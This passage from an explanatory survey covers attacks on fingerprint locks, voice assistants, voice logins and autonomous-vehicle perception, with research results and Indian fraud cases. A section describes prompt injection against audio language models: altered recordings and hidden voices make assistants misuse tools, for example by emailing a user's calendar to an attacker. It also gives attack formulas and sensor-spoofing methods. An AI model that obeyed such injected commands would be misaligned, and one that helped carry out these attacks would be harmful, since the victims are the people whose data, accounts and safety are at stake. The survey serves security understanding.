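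The attack used two flaws in how phones handled failed attempts. Many phones did not count an attempt that ended in a technical error, and some kept comparing prints while supposedly locked. Using one flaw or the other, the researchers got unlimited tries on all eight phones running Android or Huawei's HarmonyOS, and 15 tries instead of five on two iPhones. Only the iPhones encrypted the data from the sensor, which prevented the researchers from inserting their own fingerprint images.

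They estimated the chance of success after t seconds as:

1 − (1 − r·FAR)^(s·t)

Here r is the number of enrolled fingers, FAR is the false accept rate for one finger, and s is the number of pictures submitted per second. At one picture per second and a false accept rate of 1 in 50,000, the expected time for one enrolled finger is 50,000 seconds, or about 13.9 hours. Estimates for six phones ranged from 2.9 to 13.9 hours with one enrolled finger, and from 40 minutes to 2.8 hours with as many fingers as each phone allowed. Most Android phones ask for the passcode after 72 hours without an unlock, which leaves enough time for any of these attacks.

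The times are calculated, not measured in actual break-ins. Chen and He ran their detailed test on one phone, using pictures from a different kind of sensor that they had converted to look like the phone's own. The phone accepted 71% of 200 converted pictures of matching prints. All 1,000 non-matching pictures passed the liveness check, but none opened the phone. If conversion also spoiled 29% of the strangers' prints that would otherwise be accepted, the expected time would rise from 13.9 hours to nearly 20. The attacker would also need prints from tens of thousands of different fingers, since repeating the same ones adds little.

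Chen and He recommended that phone makers limit the number of cancelled attempts and encrypt the link to the sensor. They do not report which makers did so. The phones they tested ran software from 2021 or earlier, so the tests do not establish whether phones sold in 2026 have the same flaws. A software update can correct how a phone counts attempts, but encrypting the link may require a different sensor.

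Unlimited tries would also help someone who is copying a particular finger, because they could test different versions of the copy until one worked.

### How well do detectors recognise fake fingers?

The Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet) has compared fake-finger detectors since 2009. For the 2025 edition, the organisers gave entrants no training data, so nobody could tune a system to the competition's own fakes. Orrù and colleagues tested three systems, one from a Brazilian university team (UNIFESP) and two from the companies Dermalog and JIIOV, on prints from two optical scanners. Each system had to detect fakes and check whether the print belonged to the right person.

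| System | Fakes passed as live | Live fingers flagged as fake | Fakes accepted as the right person | Right person rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 16% | 7% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| Dermalog | 96% | 1% | 51% | 19% |
| JIIOV | 27% | 1% | 16% | 19% |

UNIFESP's system accepted almost no fakes but also rejected nearly every genuine user. Dermalog's result is probably due largely to how its scores were set, since the company's entry in another part of the competition accepted only 1% to 3% of conventional fakes. JIIOV's system had the best balance between these two errors, but still accepted about one in six fakes as the right person.

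JIIOV's average combines very different results for two kinds of fake. Its system accepted about 7% of casts made with the cooperation of the finger's owner, but 46% to 49% of those made from traces left on phone screens, which is the more realistic method for a thief. Detectors often do worse on fakes made with materials or methods absent from their training data, and researchers still treat this as a central problem. *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), for example, describes a new detector and tests it on fakes made of materials that were not used in its training.

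A new sensor can also cause a system to reject live fingers. In a separate test of prints photographed by phone cameras, Dermalog's system was at least 95% accurate on two iPhones and a Samsung, but it flagged 93% of live fingers as fake on a Huawei phone that was missing from its training data. The competition included no ultrasonic sensors, so its results do not update the Talos findings on those.

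LivDet2025 also tested adversarial perturbations for the first time. The organisers used a transfer attack: they trained a substitute detector on older fingerprint images, calculated slight changes that made pictures of fakes look live to it, and gave the altered pictures to the three systems. The attack clearly worked only on JIIOV's system, which passed more fakes in four of the seven groups tested. In one group, the share it passed rose from 31% to 78%. UNIFESP's system caught more of the fakes after they were altered. Dermalog's often could not extract any features from the altered pictures and rejected up to 88% of a group for that reason.

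Optimising a fake could therefore make it less likely to fool a lock if the attacker doesn't know which detector the lock uses. The organisers call their attack relatively naive and expect better methods to do more damage. They altered only image files, so an attacker would have to inject the altered image after the sensor, as in BrutePrint, or make a cast that preserved the slight changes.

### What a successful print gives access to

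One target is a stolen phone, which the thief must physically have to attack. Its value to the thief depends on what else the fingerprint unlocks. Chen and He found that the phones they attacked kept a single count of failed fingerprint attempts for the screen lock and other apps, and that unlocking the screen reset the count. Someone who knew the passcode could therefore keep trying fingerprints in many payment apps, including PayPal, without reaching the limit.

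A door reader may store the fingerprints of everyone who works in the building. If it compares each visitor's print with 100 stored prints at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger has about a 1% chance of being accepted on each try, and using a MasterPrint would raise that chance. The reward depends on what is behind the door, and a burglar may find it easier to force the lock or follow an employee inside.

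In a national identity scheme, one method of faking fingerprints can work against millions of people. India's Aadhaar scheme links a 12-digit number to each person's fingerprints and other details. Its payment system, AePS, lets people withdraw cash through a local agent by giving the number and pressing a finger on a reader. A fraudster with the number and a copied print can therefore withdraw a victim's money without stealing a phone or card.

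In 2022 police in Cyberabad, near Hyderabad, arrested a gang that they said had collected the names, Aadhaar numbers and fingerprints of more than 10,000 people from downloaded land registration documents. Biometric Update's *Gang spoofing fingerprint biometrics busted by India's Cyberabad police* reports that officers seized 2,500 cloned prints and 340,000 rupees (about $4,360) in cash. Deccan Herald's *Cybercrime gang stealing money using fake thumbprints busted in UP* describes a 2023 case in Uttar Pradesh in which police seized 194 cloned thumbprints from two men who had allegedly learned the method from online videos. Biometric Update's *Indian PM warned of rising Aadhaar payment fraud* cites a member of parliament who said the victims were often among the most vulnerable people in society.

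These cases are strong evidence that criminals have used cast fingers at scale, but the total is hard to establish. India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (2024) states that the national crime bureau keeps no separate figures for cloning. The available counts cover AePS fraud of every kind. They come from the home ministry, MicroSave's consultancy report *Frauds—the Achilles’ heel of AePS transactions?* (2025), and two replies to parliament by India's Ministry of Finance, *Aadhaar-enabled Payment System* (2023) and *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026).

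| Period | What the figure counts | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to March 2022 | complaints to the central bank's ombudsman | 293 |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | complaints to the central bank's ombudsman | 1,829 |
| 2023 | registered cases, at 11% of 1.13 million cyber financial frauds (MicroSave) | about 124,000 |
| up to July 2024 | incidents that citizens reported to a national website | about 29,000 |
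| April 2024 to March 2025 | frauds reported by banks, including other Aadhaar fraud | 366 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | frauds reported by banks, including other Aadhaar fraud | 3,319 |

MicroSave's figure for one year is more than four times the home ministry's running total, and the two are hard to reconcile. The ombudsman's first period lasted only 140 days, so complaints per day rose about 2.4 times, much less than the raw numbers suggest. Since July 2024, banks have reported only payment cases they conclude were frauds against the bank itself, so the last two rows probably leave out many victims.

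The banks' 3,319 cases involved 21.9 million rupees, or about 6,600 rupees (well under $100) each. AePS and other Aadhaar fraud made up 55% of the digital payment frauds that banks reported that year but only 6% of the money involved. This fits an attack that earns little per victim but is cheap to repeat. If each of the 2,500 Cyberabad clones had brought in 6,600 rupees, the gang would have made 16.5 million rupees.

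The authorities have tried to make this fraud harder and less profitable. By July 2023 the agency that runs Aadhaar had introduced software that checks whether a print comes from a live finger. The home ministry was still warning in 2024 about withdrawals with "dummy fingers or rubber fingers", according to Biometric Update's *India envisages additional measures against growing Aadhaar-enabled payments fraud*. Other measures included a limit of 50,000 rupees a month on withdrawals, an option for customers to switch AePS off, and a biometric check on the agent for each transaction.

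### When a fingerprint leaks

A leaked fingerprint is harder to replace than a leaked password. Its owner can enrol another finger, but has at most nine left, and the leaked print still works wherever the old finger is enrolled. A print on a property deed may remain useful to criminals for decades. Fingerprints were also never very secret, since people leave them on glasses and phone screens.

The way phones store fingerprints may offer some protection. Chen and He note that phones keep a mathematical template instead of a picture of the print, and they describe these templates as irreversible. But Bontrager and colleagues say someone could potentially reconstruct an image from a template made of minutiae, although it would look artificial. Protecting the Aadhaar database would not have helped the Indian victims, because the gangs took the prints from other records, according to police. These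 accounts are compatible with the Aadhaar agency's 2023 statement that nobody had reported any cloning of its data.

A leaked print is harmless to its owner only if the system can distinguish a copy from a live finger, also requires something else, or no longer accepts that finger. Aadhaar holders can lock their biometrics, and Aadhaar also offers face recognition with a liveness check, according to a government reply published by TaxGuru (2026). Locking stops a thief from using the copied print, but the owner can't withdraw money with that finger either until they unlock their biometrics.

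## How are voice assistants and voice logins deceived?

People share recordings of their voices in voicemail greetings, videos and online meetings even more freely than they leave fingerprints. But many voice assistants accept commands in any voice, so an attacker may not need a recording.

Voice systems can use speech recognition to turn sound into words and speaker verification to check whether a voice belongs to a particular person. A smart speaker that plays music for any guest needs only speech recognition, while a bank that lets customers log in by voice needs speaker verification and often uses speech recognition too. Attackers target speech recognition to make a device carry out a command its owner never gave, and speaker verification to impersonate a customer.

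### Commands hidden in speech and music

DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, receives sound as 16,000 numbers per second and groups them into 50 frames per second. For each frame, a neural network gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. The software then looks for the most probable phrase, merging repeated letters and then dropping blanks, so that a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb".

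Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, set out to make DeepSpeech transcribe any recording as any phrase they chose. For a recording x, a target phrase t and an added sound d, they solved:

minimise over d: ‖d‖² + c·loss(x + d, t), subject to loudness of d relative to x ≤ τ

The loss is −log P(t | x + d), where P adds up the probabilities of all letter sequences that reduce to the target phrase. The constant c sets how much weight matching the target gets relative to keeping the added sound small. Whenever the program finds a sound that works, it lowers the cap τ and searches for a quieter one, stopping when it can't find one.

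Carlini and Wagner tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe each of 100 recordings as ten different wrong phrases, and counted a success only if every letter matched. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth as high. Each calculation took about an hour on one graphics card. The method also worked on classical music, though with a louder added sound, and it could make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence. But Carlini and Wagner knew the model's internals and gave it the altered files directly, without a loudspeaker or a microphone.

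*CommanderSong* (2018) describes an attempt to play such sounds through the air. The researchers hid commands in songs by optimising against Kaldi, another open recogniser. Loudspeakers and microphones distort sound, so they included random noise in the calculation, just as attackers on cameras average over viewpoints and lighting. They knew of no assistant that ran on Kaldi, so they recorded the songs on a phone 1.5 metres from the loudspeaker and passed the recordings to Kaldi. It correctly decoded 60% to 96% of a command's words, depending on the command and the loudspeaker. The paper reports this share as the success rate, but an assistant might have carried out fewer commands than the figures suggest.

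Making the songs robust enough to play aloud also made the changes easier to hear. The added sound had roughly 70% as much power as the song, and about 65% of people in an online survey noticed something abnormal. Many blamed the loudspeaker or thought the song sounded like a radio, and none could make out a word of the command. That may be enough for an attacker, since listeners have little reason to suspect that a badly reproduced song contains a hidden command.

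### Do hidden commands work on other recognisers?

A song on the radio could attack thousands of devices, but only if it also deceives recognisers other than the one it was made for. *CommanderSong* reports that songs made for Kaldi delivered "open the door" and "good night" every time on iFLYTEK, a commercial recogniser popular in China. A third command, "airplane mode on", never worked on iFLYTEK's phone app. None of the songs tested on DeepSpeech worked.

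Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, tested transfer under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used to start training. They then made 17,243 altered recordings, each meant to be transcribed as one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door", and played each to the other copies. None transferred, nor did any of the 239,968 recordings made with a second optimisation method. Even copies trained with the same starting numbers did not make the same mistakes, which Abdullah and colleagues attribute to small random variations in graphics cards' calculations.

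Altered recordings transferred only when the target phrase was close to what the speaker had said, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb", and such phrases are of little use to an attacker. When the target was the recogniser's second most likely transcription, 6.5% of lightly altered recordings and 40% of heavily altered ones transferred.

These results differ sharply from those for images, where attacks often transfer between models. They rule out reusing a calculated command on unrelated recognisers only for the methods and the one model design tested, but they suggest that it is unlikely to work more generally. Without transfer, an attacker needs the internals of the exact model in the victim's device. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFLYTEK was an exception because it used an adjusted version of the same Kaldi model. They also point out that attacks on earlier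 stages, such as the signal processing before the neural network, depend much less on the model.

### Commands carried by ultrasound and light

Ultrasonic attacks use a flaw in the microphone, so they are a form of sensor spoofing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent voice commands at frequencies above 20 kHz, which people cannot hear. A perfect microphone would produce an output proportional to its input, s, but the output of a real one is closer to A·s + B·s². Let m be the voice command and f the ultrasonic frequency that carries it, so that s = (1 + m)·cos(2πft). The squared term is then:

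B·s² = (B/2)·(1 + 2m + m²) + (B/2)·(1 + m)²·cos(4πft)

A filter behind the microphone removes everything at ultrasonic frequencies, including the last term and all of A·s. The remaining signal includes B·m, a copy of the command at ordinary voice frequencies, and some distortion from m². The recogniser therefore receives a fairly normal voice command that nobody in the room heard. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the recogniser.

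Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 16 voice-controlled products and succeeded on nearly all of them, at distances between 2 and 175 centimetres. The iPhone 6 Plus was the most resistant, responding only to its wake phrase from 2 centimetres away. Noise reduced the success rate for longer commands. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. It still recognised the shorter "Hey Siri" 90% of the time with street noise. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a separate study of the same kind of attack, reports somewhat longer distances.

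More power does not easily extend the attack's range, because the ultrasonic loudspeaker has a similar flaw and starts to produce an audible command. Other researchers later split the signal among 61 loudspeakers and reached about 7.6 metres in the open.

Light can carry a command much further. In *Light Commands* (2020), whose findings became public in 2019, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues varied a laser's brightness to match a recorded command and aimed it at a device's microphone. The microphone produced an electrical signal as if it had picked up the sound. Part of the effect came from light generating a current in the microphone's chip. Covering the chip with opaque resin stopped this, but the microphone still responded when the beam hit its membrane, probably because the light made the membrane vibrate.

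Sugawara and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised every test command three times in a row. Using a laser no stronger than a legal laser pointer, they met this standard on two smart speakers from the far end of a 110-metre corridor. They also controlled a Google Home speaker on a fourth-floor window sill from a bell tower 75 metres away, through closed double glazing. Attacks on phones needed a stronger beam and a shorter distance.

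| Method | Device | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song (*CommanderSong*) | phone recording passed to Kaldi | 1.5 m | 60–96% of words |
| Ultrasound (Zhang and colleagues) | Amazon Echo | 1.65 m | whole command recognised |
| Ultrasound (Zhang and colleagues) | iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | whole command recognised |
| Ultrasound (Zhang and colleagues) | Audi Q3 | 10 cm | whole command recognised |
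| Ultrasound (*Inaudible Voice Commands*) | Android phone | 3 m | 100% of attempts |
| Ultrasound (*Inaudible Voice Commands*) | Amazon Echo | 2 m | 80% of attempts |
| Weak laser (Sugawara and colleagues) | Google Home | at least 110 m | all commands, three times in a row |
| Stronger laser (Sugawara and colleagues) | iPhone XR | 10 m | all commands, three times in a row |
| Stronger laser (Sugawara and colleagues) | Samsung Galaxy S9 | 5 m | all commands, three times in a row |

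The light must reach the microphone directly, so a curtain or shelf in its path stops the attack. The success rate can also drop abruptly with distance. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands from 20 metres but none from 27 metres.

### What a false command could reach

What an attacker gains depends on what the owner has connected to the assistant. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues could place calls, open websites and switch a phone to airplane mode. Two years later, smart speakers also controlled locks, garage doors, shopping accounts and cars. Sugawara and colleagues examined how well these were protected.

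By default, smart speakers did not check who was speaking. When an owner switched on voice recognition, Google and Amazon speakers refused purchases by unfamiliar voices but still unlocked doors for them. Phones did check the voice, but only for the wake phrase, so "Hey Siri" could be in a woman's voice and the rest of the command in a man's. The researchers enrolled a woman's voice on four phones and tablets, and on each device at least one of only 18 ready-made synthetic voices passed the check.

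Some sensitive commands required a spoken PIN. Amazon's assistant allowed three wrong PINs before requiring the phone app, but Google left PIN checking to the makers of connected devices, and one popular smart lock allowed unlimited wrong guesses. The researchers wrote a program that spoke every four-digit code, at about 13 seconds per attempt. Trying all 10,000 takes 36 hours, so finding the right one takes about 18 hours on average. Voice-controlled garage doors often required no PIN.

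The cars were harder to steal. The group used an unofficial add-on to locate and unlock a Tesla without a PIN but could not start it without the key nearby. Ford's own service required a PIN but did not limit guesses. The researchers could open the doors and start the engine, but it stopped as soon as they shifted out of park. They informed the manufacturers before publishing, so these findings describe products as they were in 2019.

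Most of these rewards also require the attacker to go to the victim's home. A burglar has to walk through the unlocked door, and someone who orders goods on the victim's account has to collect the parcel. Each attack therefore takes time and risks capture, which limits how many victims an attacker can profitably target.

### Assistants built on audio language models

Newer assistants can remove that limit, because they can act on email, calendars and files in response to any recording they process. They use audio language models, which take in sound and text together and answer without transcribing the sound first. Many can also operate other software through tool calls. The user's instructions and the material to be processed may both reach the model as sound, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the model is only supposed to process,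 such as a meeting recording to be summarised.

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes an early test of an attack played through the air. The researchers optimised a short noise against Qwen2-Audio, an open model, and played it from a cheap laptop. The attack succeeded in 70% of trials, and more often when they trained the noise to withstand other noise.

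Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, altered recordings that a victim might upload, such as a song or a lecture. They assumed an attacker who knows the model's internals but not what the user will ask, so they optimised each recording over 100 user requests to make the model begin its answer with the attacker's text whatever the request. The optimisation also increased the model's attention to the recording and reduced its attention to the user. They shaped the added sound like the echo of a room, which people tend to accept as natural.

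The researchers tested 13 open models on requests not used in the optimisation. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing the user's request, giving out a malicious link and misusing tools. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to attack. Three of the models could use tools, and the most ambitious attack tried to make them read the user's calendar and email its contents to the attacker. It succeeded in 95% of trials with Ultravox, 83% with Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% with Voxtral-Mini. The rate for Voxtral-Mini was lower because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

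Chen and colleagues then sent recordings that had worked on their own copies of two models to commercial services run by Microsoft and Mistral. Average success rates ranged from 53% to 98% for Microsoft's version of Phi-4-Multimodal and from 52% to 97% for Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. Tool misuse worked in 58% of trials on Microsoft's service and 65% on Mistral's. Because the researchers had selected recordings that already worked, these rates measure how often successful attacks transfer to the commercial services rather than the chance that a new attack will succeed.

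This is consistent with the failures that Abdullah and colleagues found, because these services used published models or closely related ones, so the attacker could practise on something very similar to the target. As more companies build products on open models, keeping a model's details secret protects them less. Altering one 15-second passage took between about half an hour and two hours on two graphics cards, depending on the length of the recording. The attacker can then post the file where many people will ask their assistants about it. However, the attack works less often in longer recordings. In one test, the success rate was 97% when the altered passage was part of a one-minute recording and 58% when it was part of a ten-minute one.

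A command can also work without any access to the model. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) took recordings of a user giving ordinary instructions and mixed in a second voice speaking a command, which began with a phrase resembling a system notice. They disguised the second voice in ten ways, such as speeding it up, distorting it, putting it on an ultrasonic carrier or translating the command into a foreign language. They tested 11 models in a sandbox, a closed environment where the tools were harmless imitations.

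The models followed the attacker's command in 49% of trials on average. The rate was 69% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio and 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest. A low rate did not necessarily mean better security, since Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of ordinary instructions when not under attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that better understands quiet, distorted or foreign speech is more useful to both its owner and an attacker.

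Ultrasonic commands worked in 82% of trials, translated commands in 72% and whispered commands in only 6%. Since translation requires no special equipment, an attacker may gain little from a difficult calculation if the model can process a language the user doesn't understand. These disguises depend on the user ignoring or misunderstanding a voice in the background, which is more plausible in a café than in a quiet kitchen.

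| Study | What the researchers attacked | How the attack reached it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* | Qwen2-Audio | noise from a laptop loudspeaker | 70% or more |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 open models | altered recording | 79–96%, by kind of misbehaviour |
| Chen and colleagues | Microsoft and Mistral services | recordings that had worked on open models | 52–98%, by kind of misbehaviour |
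| Liu and colleagues | 11 open and commercial models | second voice mixed with the user's | 27–69%, by model |

Liu and colleagues also played commands through loudspeakers at different distances. Inaudible commands weakened more with distance than commands that people could hear but not understand, such as those in a foreign language. They report that selected attacks also worked on a commercial phone with a built-in AI agent. The user may notice that something has gone wrong, however, because Gemini 3 Pro completed the user's own request in only 41% of trials under attack.

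### Have thieves used inaudible commands?

None of these studies reports a theft carried out with an inaudible command. The researchers attacked their own devices, test accounts or sandboxes. A real theft might be hard to recognise because the victim would hear nothing, but the victim could check the list of commands kept in the smart speaker's online account. Sugawara and colleagues used these lists to confirm many of their successful attacks.

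Inaudible commands are difficult for a thief to use. Ultrasound usually works only within a few metres, and street noise can drown out a longer command. A laser needs careful aim and a clear view of the microphone. The device may also reveal the attack by lighting up or answering aloud. If the house is empty and the speaker responds to any voice, the thief can simply shout through the letterbox. An inaudible command is therefore worth the effort mainly when people are nearby or the speaker is too far away to pick up a shout.

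Confirmation prompts help if the attacker cannot answer them. Voxtral-Mini's prompts prevented many unauthorised emails because the attacker had prepared the recording in advance and could not reply. An attacker with a laser can send a "yes" or the PIN through the same beam as the command. Requiring the phone to be unlocked first is harder to get around with sound alone.

Altered recordings avoid the problems of distance and noise, and the attacker never has to go near the victim, so they are the more serious threat to assistants that can send email or download files without asking. The attacker still needs a close copy of the model and a victim who gives the recording to an assistant with useful tools. The experiments show that this can work on commercial services, but not that criminals have done it.

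### Logging in with someone else's voice

A voice login compares a caller's speech with a voiceprint, a list of numbers calculated from recordings the customer made when enrolling. As with faces, the software accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. A fixed phrase is easy to record and replay, so stricter systems require a random one. The caller must then pass three tests at once: the speaker verifier must accept the voice, a speech recogniser must find the right words, and a fake-speech detector must classify the speaker as a real person.

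The fake-speech detector is necessary because speaker verification is poor at rejecting good copies of a voice. *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) tested 474 high-quality synthetic recordings that imitated 48 people. Depending on the verifier, between 60% and almost 100% were accepted as the real person. Amazon's commercial verifier, Connect Voice ID, accepted 69%. The fake-speech detectors in the study passed only about 2% to 4% of the same recordings, so they provided nearly all the protection against copied voices.

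Researchers compare such detectors in a public contest called ASVspoof. In 2019 the winning system had an equal error rate of 0.22%, and the runner-up 1.86%. The 2021 edition added recordings sent over telephone lines, and one detector achieved 0.82% on that harder material. These figures don't measure how well the detectors catch fakes altered specifically to deceive them, because the contest included none until a later edition, ASVspoof 5, added adversarial attacks.

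Kassis and Hengartner looked for features that fake-speech detectors rely on and an attacker can change. Real recordings contain breathing, room echo and faint background noise, while synthetic speech may have unnaturally silent gaps and traces of the program that produced it. They made seven small changes to each fake to hide these differences. Six were ordinary sound processing, and the last optimised the recording against a substitute speaker verifier. None required contact with the system under attack. The attacker needed about 15 minutes of the victim's speech in advance and about four seconds to prepare each attempt, which is fast enough to respond when a login requires a random phrase.

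They combined 14 detectors with five verifiers and calculated the chance of passing all three tests within three or six tries. The table gives their results for four combinations. The single-try column is calculated from their figures.

| Detector and verifier | 1 try | 3 tries | 6 tries | 6 tries with unaltered fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN with Amazon Voice ID (lowest) | 1.7% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 3.8% |
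| WAV2VEC with Amazon Voice ID | 3.0% | 8.6% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| SSNet with Amazon Voice ID | 40% | 79% | 96% | 8.7% |
| MCG with a research verifier (highest) | 57% | 92% | 99% | 10.8% |

The often-quoted figure of 99% therefore applies to the weakest combination after six tries. It also depends on treating the tries as independent, which may overstate the attacker's chances, as it can with fake fingers. The researchers defend this assumption by noting that an attacker can switch speech generators or train one on other recordings of the victim.

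Telephone lines remove some of the sound that the changes affect, and the attack worked less well over the phone. WAV2VEC, the detector best suited to phone calls, accepted 6% of the altered fakes as real, up from 1.5% of the unaltered ones. The seven other detectors tested on calls accepted between 22% and 57% of the altered fakes. The changes also made the fakes less convincing to people. In a small listening test, listeners judged an altered fake to be a different person from the one it imitated in half of their answers, compared with 30% for the unaltered fakes.

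The detectors were open research systems because the makers of commercial detectors did not provide access. No bank took part, so the results don't measure how likely an attacker is to get into a real account. Kassis and Hengartner named Citibank and First Direct as banks that had introduced voice login. Amazon's verifier had no fake-speech detector when they tested it, and Amazon added one after they reported their findings. Banks may also have changed their checks since then.

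A voice login offers a fraudster a larger and more direct reward than most smart speakers do, but it allows fewer tries. At a success rate of 8.6% for three tries, a fraudster would need to attack about 12 customers for each success, or about 34 if further tries never helped. Each customer requires a separate set of voice recordings, and an attack through a banking app may also require the customer's PIN. Fraudsters therefore have more reason to target a few people with large balances and many public recordings, unless a single leak supplies both recordings and account details for many customers.

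## Can attackers make an autonomous vehicle misread the road, and who would gain?

Researchers have deceived the cameras, lidar and radar that cars use, mostly in simulations or on separate components rather than on complete cars in traffic. Someone who makes a car misread the road may injure people or block traffic, but will seldom earn anything by it, whereas a fraudster who gets past a voice login may reach somebody's money.

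### From a camera frame to the brakes

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes an autonomous vehicle's software as three stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of lanes, signs and other road users. Planning works out where the car is, predicts how the others will move and chooses a path. Control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so if perception reports an obstacle that isn't there, the vehicle may brake.

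A single misread camera frame usually won't make a car react. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, expect a driving system to dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames as sensor noise. At 54 km/h, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in two seconds, and a camera that takes 20 frames a second records the sign 40 times. Suppose that the planner reacts only after five detections in a row, and that the attack works independently in each frame. An attack that deceives the camera in half of the frames then has about a 47% chance of producing five detections in a row. One that works in a fifth of the frames has less than a 1% chance.

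Timing matters too, because a car that first detects a false stop sign from a few metres away is too close to stop in time.

The effect of an attack also depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual scale runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. In many cars on sale, the sign recogniser only shows the speed limit on the dashboard. A driver can ignore a strange number, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to do so.

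### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack on a car's camera comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted a few black and white stickers to make a stop sign look like a 45 mph speed limit to a neural network, while people took them for graffiti. In slightly simplified form, they solved:

minimise over d: λ·‖M·d‖ + NPS + average over x of loss(x + T(M·d), target)

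Here d is the change to the sign, and M is a mask that allows changes only where a sticker will go. The first term keeps the change small. NPS and the loss serve the same purposes as in Sharif and colleagues' formula for printed glasses. The average is taken over photographs x of real signs from many distances and angles, along with artificially altered copies. T moves and scales the stickers to fit the sign in each picture. This is a form of expectation over transformation that uses real photographs to include effects a program might miss.

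To choose where to put the stickers, the group first let the program alter any part of the sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few areas. The changes showed where the network was most sensitive, and the group put the stickers there.

They tested the design on two networks they had built, so they knew the internals of both. The stickers made the first network give the intended wrong answer in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. On the second network, they worked in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames. A poster covering the entire sign fooled the first network every time.

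Both networks were classifiers, which receive a picture already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene and identify it. A reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), argued that the attack did not yet work on detectors. But Eykholt's group soon adapted its method to YOLO, a widely used detector, and another group printed stop signs that a second detector, Faster R-CNN, consistently misidentified as other objects.

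### Pictures, light and posters

An attacker can also leave the sign alone and change the light that reaches the camera. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys several such methods. In one experiment, sunlight reflected from a round mirror onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier classify it as 80 km/h. Another used LEDs that flicker too fast for people to see but leave stripes across the image, because many cameras record a picture row by row. A third used patches that are inconspicuous by day and reflect a car's headlights back at it by night.

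A phantom is a picture of something that is not there, such as a pedestrian or a false speed limit, shown on a screen or projected onto a surface. A person sees at once that the pedestrian is flat, but a detector trained to find pedestrians in flat camera images may classify it as real. Gupta and Passerone list emergency braking and speeding as possible results. The attacker can switch the picture off afterwards, leaving no altered sign for the police to find.

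An attacker can also make a picture that looks like street art or advertising but that a detector reads as a chosen traffic sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made such pictures with an AI image generator, using a method they call DiffSign. Their 60-centimetre posters worked in 83.3% of video frames, recorded from up to 30 metres away in different light. The false 5 km/h limit worked in more than 96% of frames by day and by night, while the false stop sign's success rate fell from 85% in sunshine to 48% at night.

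The DiffSign attack worked better than its disguise. Of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might find such a poster odd, though few would guess its purpose.

Wang, He and colleagues put their pictures on the road itself, as posters measuring 2 by 4 metres, about the size of a car. They photographed road surfaces from a drone, trained a generator to produce similar images, and adjusted its output until a detector reported a vehicle where the poster lay. They compared the posters in image files with a random pattern and a plain photograph of a car, and counted a success when the detector placed a vehicle within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The table gives their results for three camera-based detectors.

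| Detector | Random pattern | Photograph of a car | Optimised road-like poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet4D | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVFormer | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |

The photograph of a car worked nearly as well as the calculated pattern against BEVDet4D, but a driver would notice the photograph lying on the road.

Using printed posters and their own camera rig, the researchers achieved a success rate of 49% in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors. In the image tests, the posters were 7 to 10 metres from the car. A car travelling at 50 km/h crosses those 3 metres in about a fifth of a second, so a camera recording 20 frames a second captures only about four frames in that range. At walking pace it captures many more, but sudden braking is much less dangerous at that speed. The researchers did not test whether a car would brake.

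Attacks on lane detection affect a car's steering. In the "dirty road" attack, Sato and colleagues designed a patch that resembled ordinary dirt on the asphalt and made a lane-centring system steer to the left. They found that an error of only 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, can take a car out of its lane.

Driving models that process images and text together may add another weakness. A model that can read a handwritten diversion notice could also read an instruction on an attacker's placard. This would be the visual equivalent of spoken prompt injection against voice assistants. The attacker would not need to optimise the placard, but people could read it too.

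### False and missing lidar points

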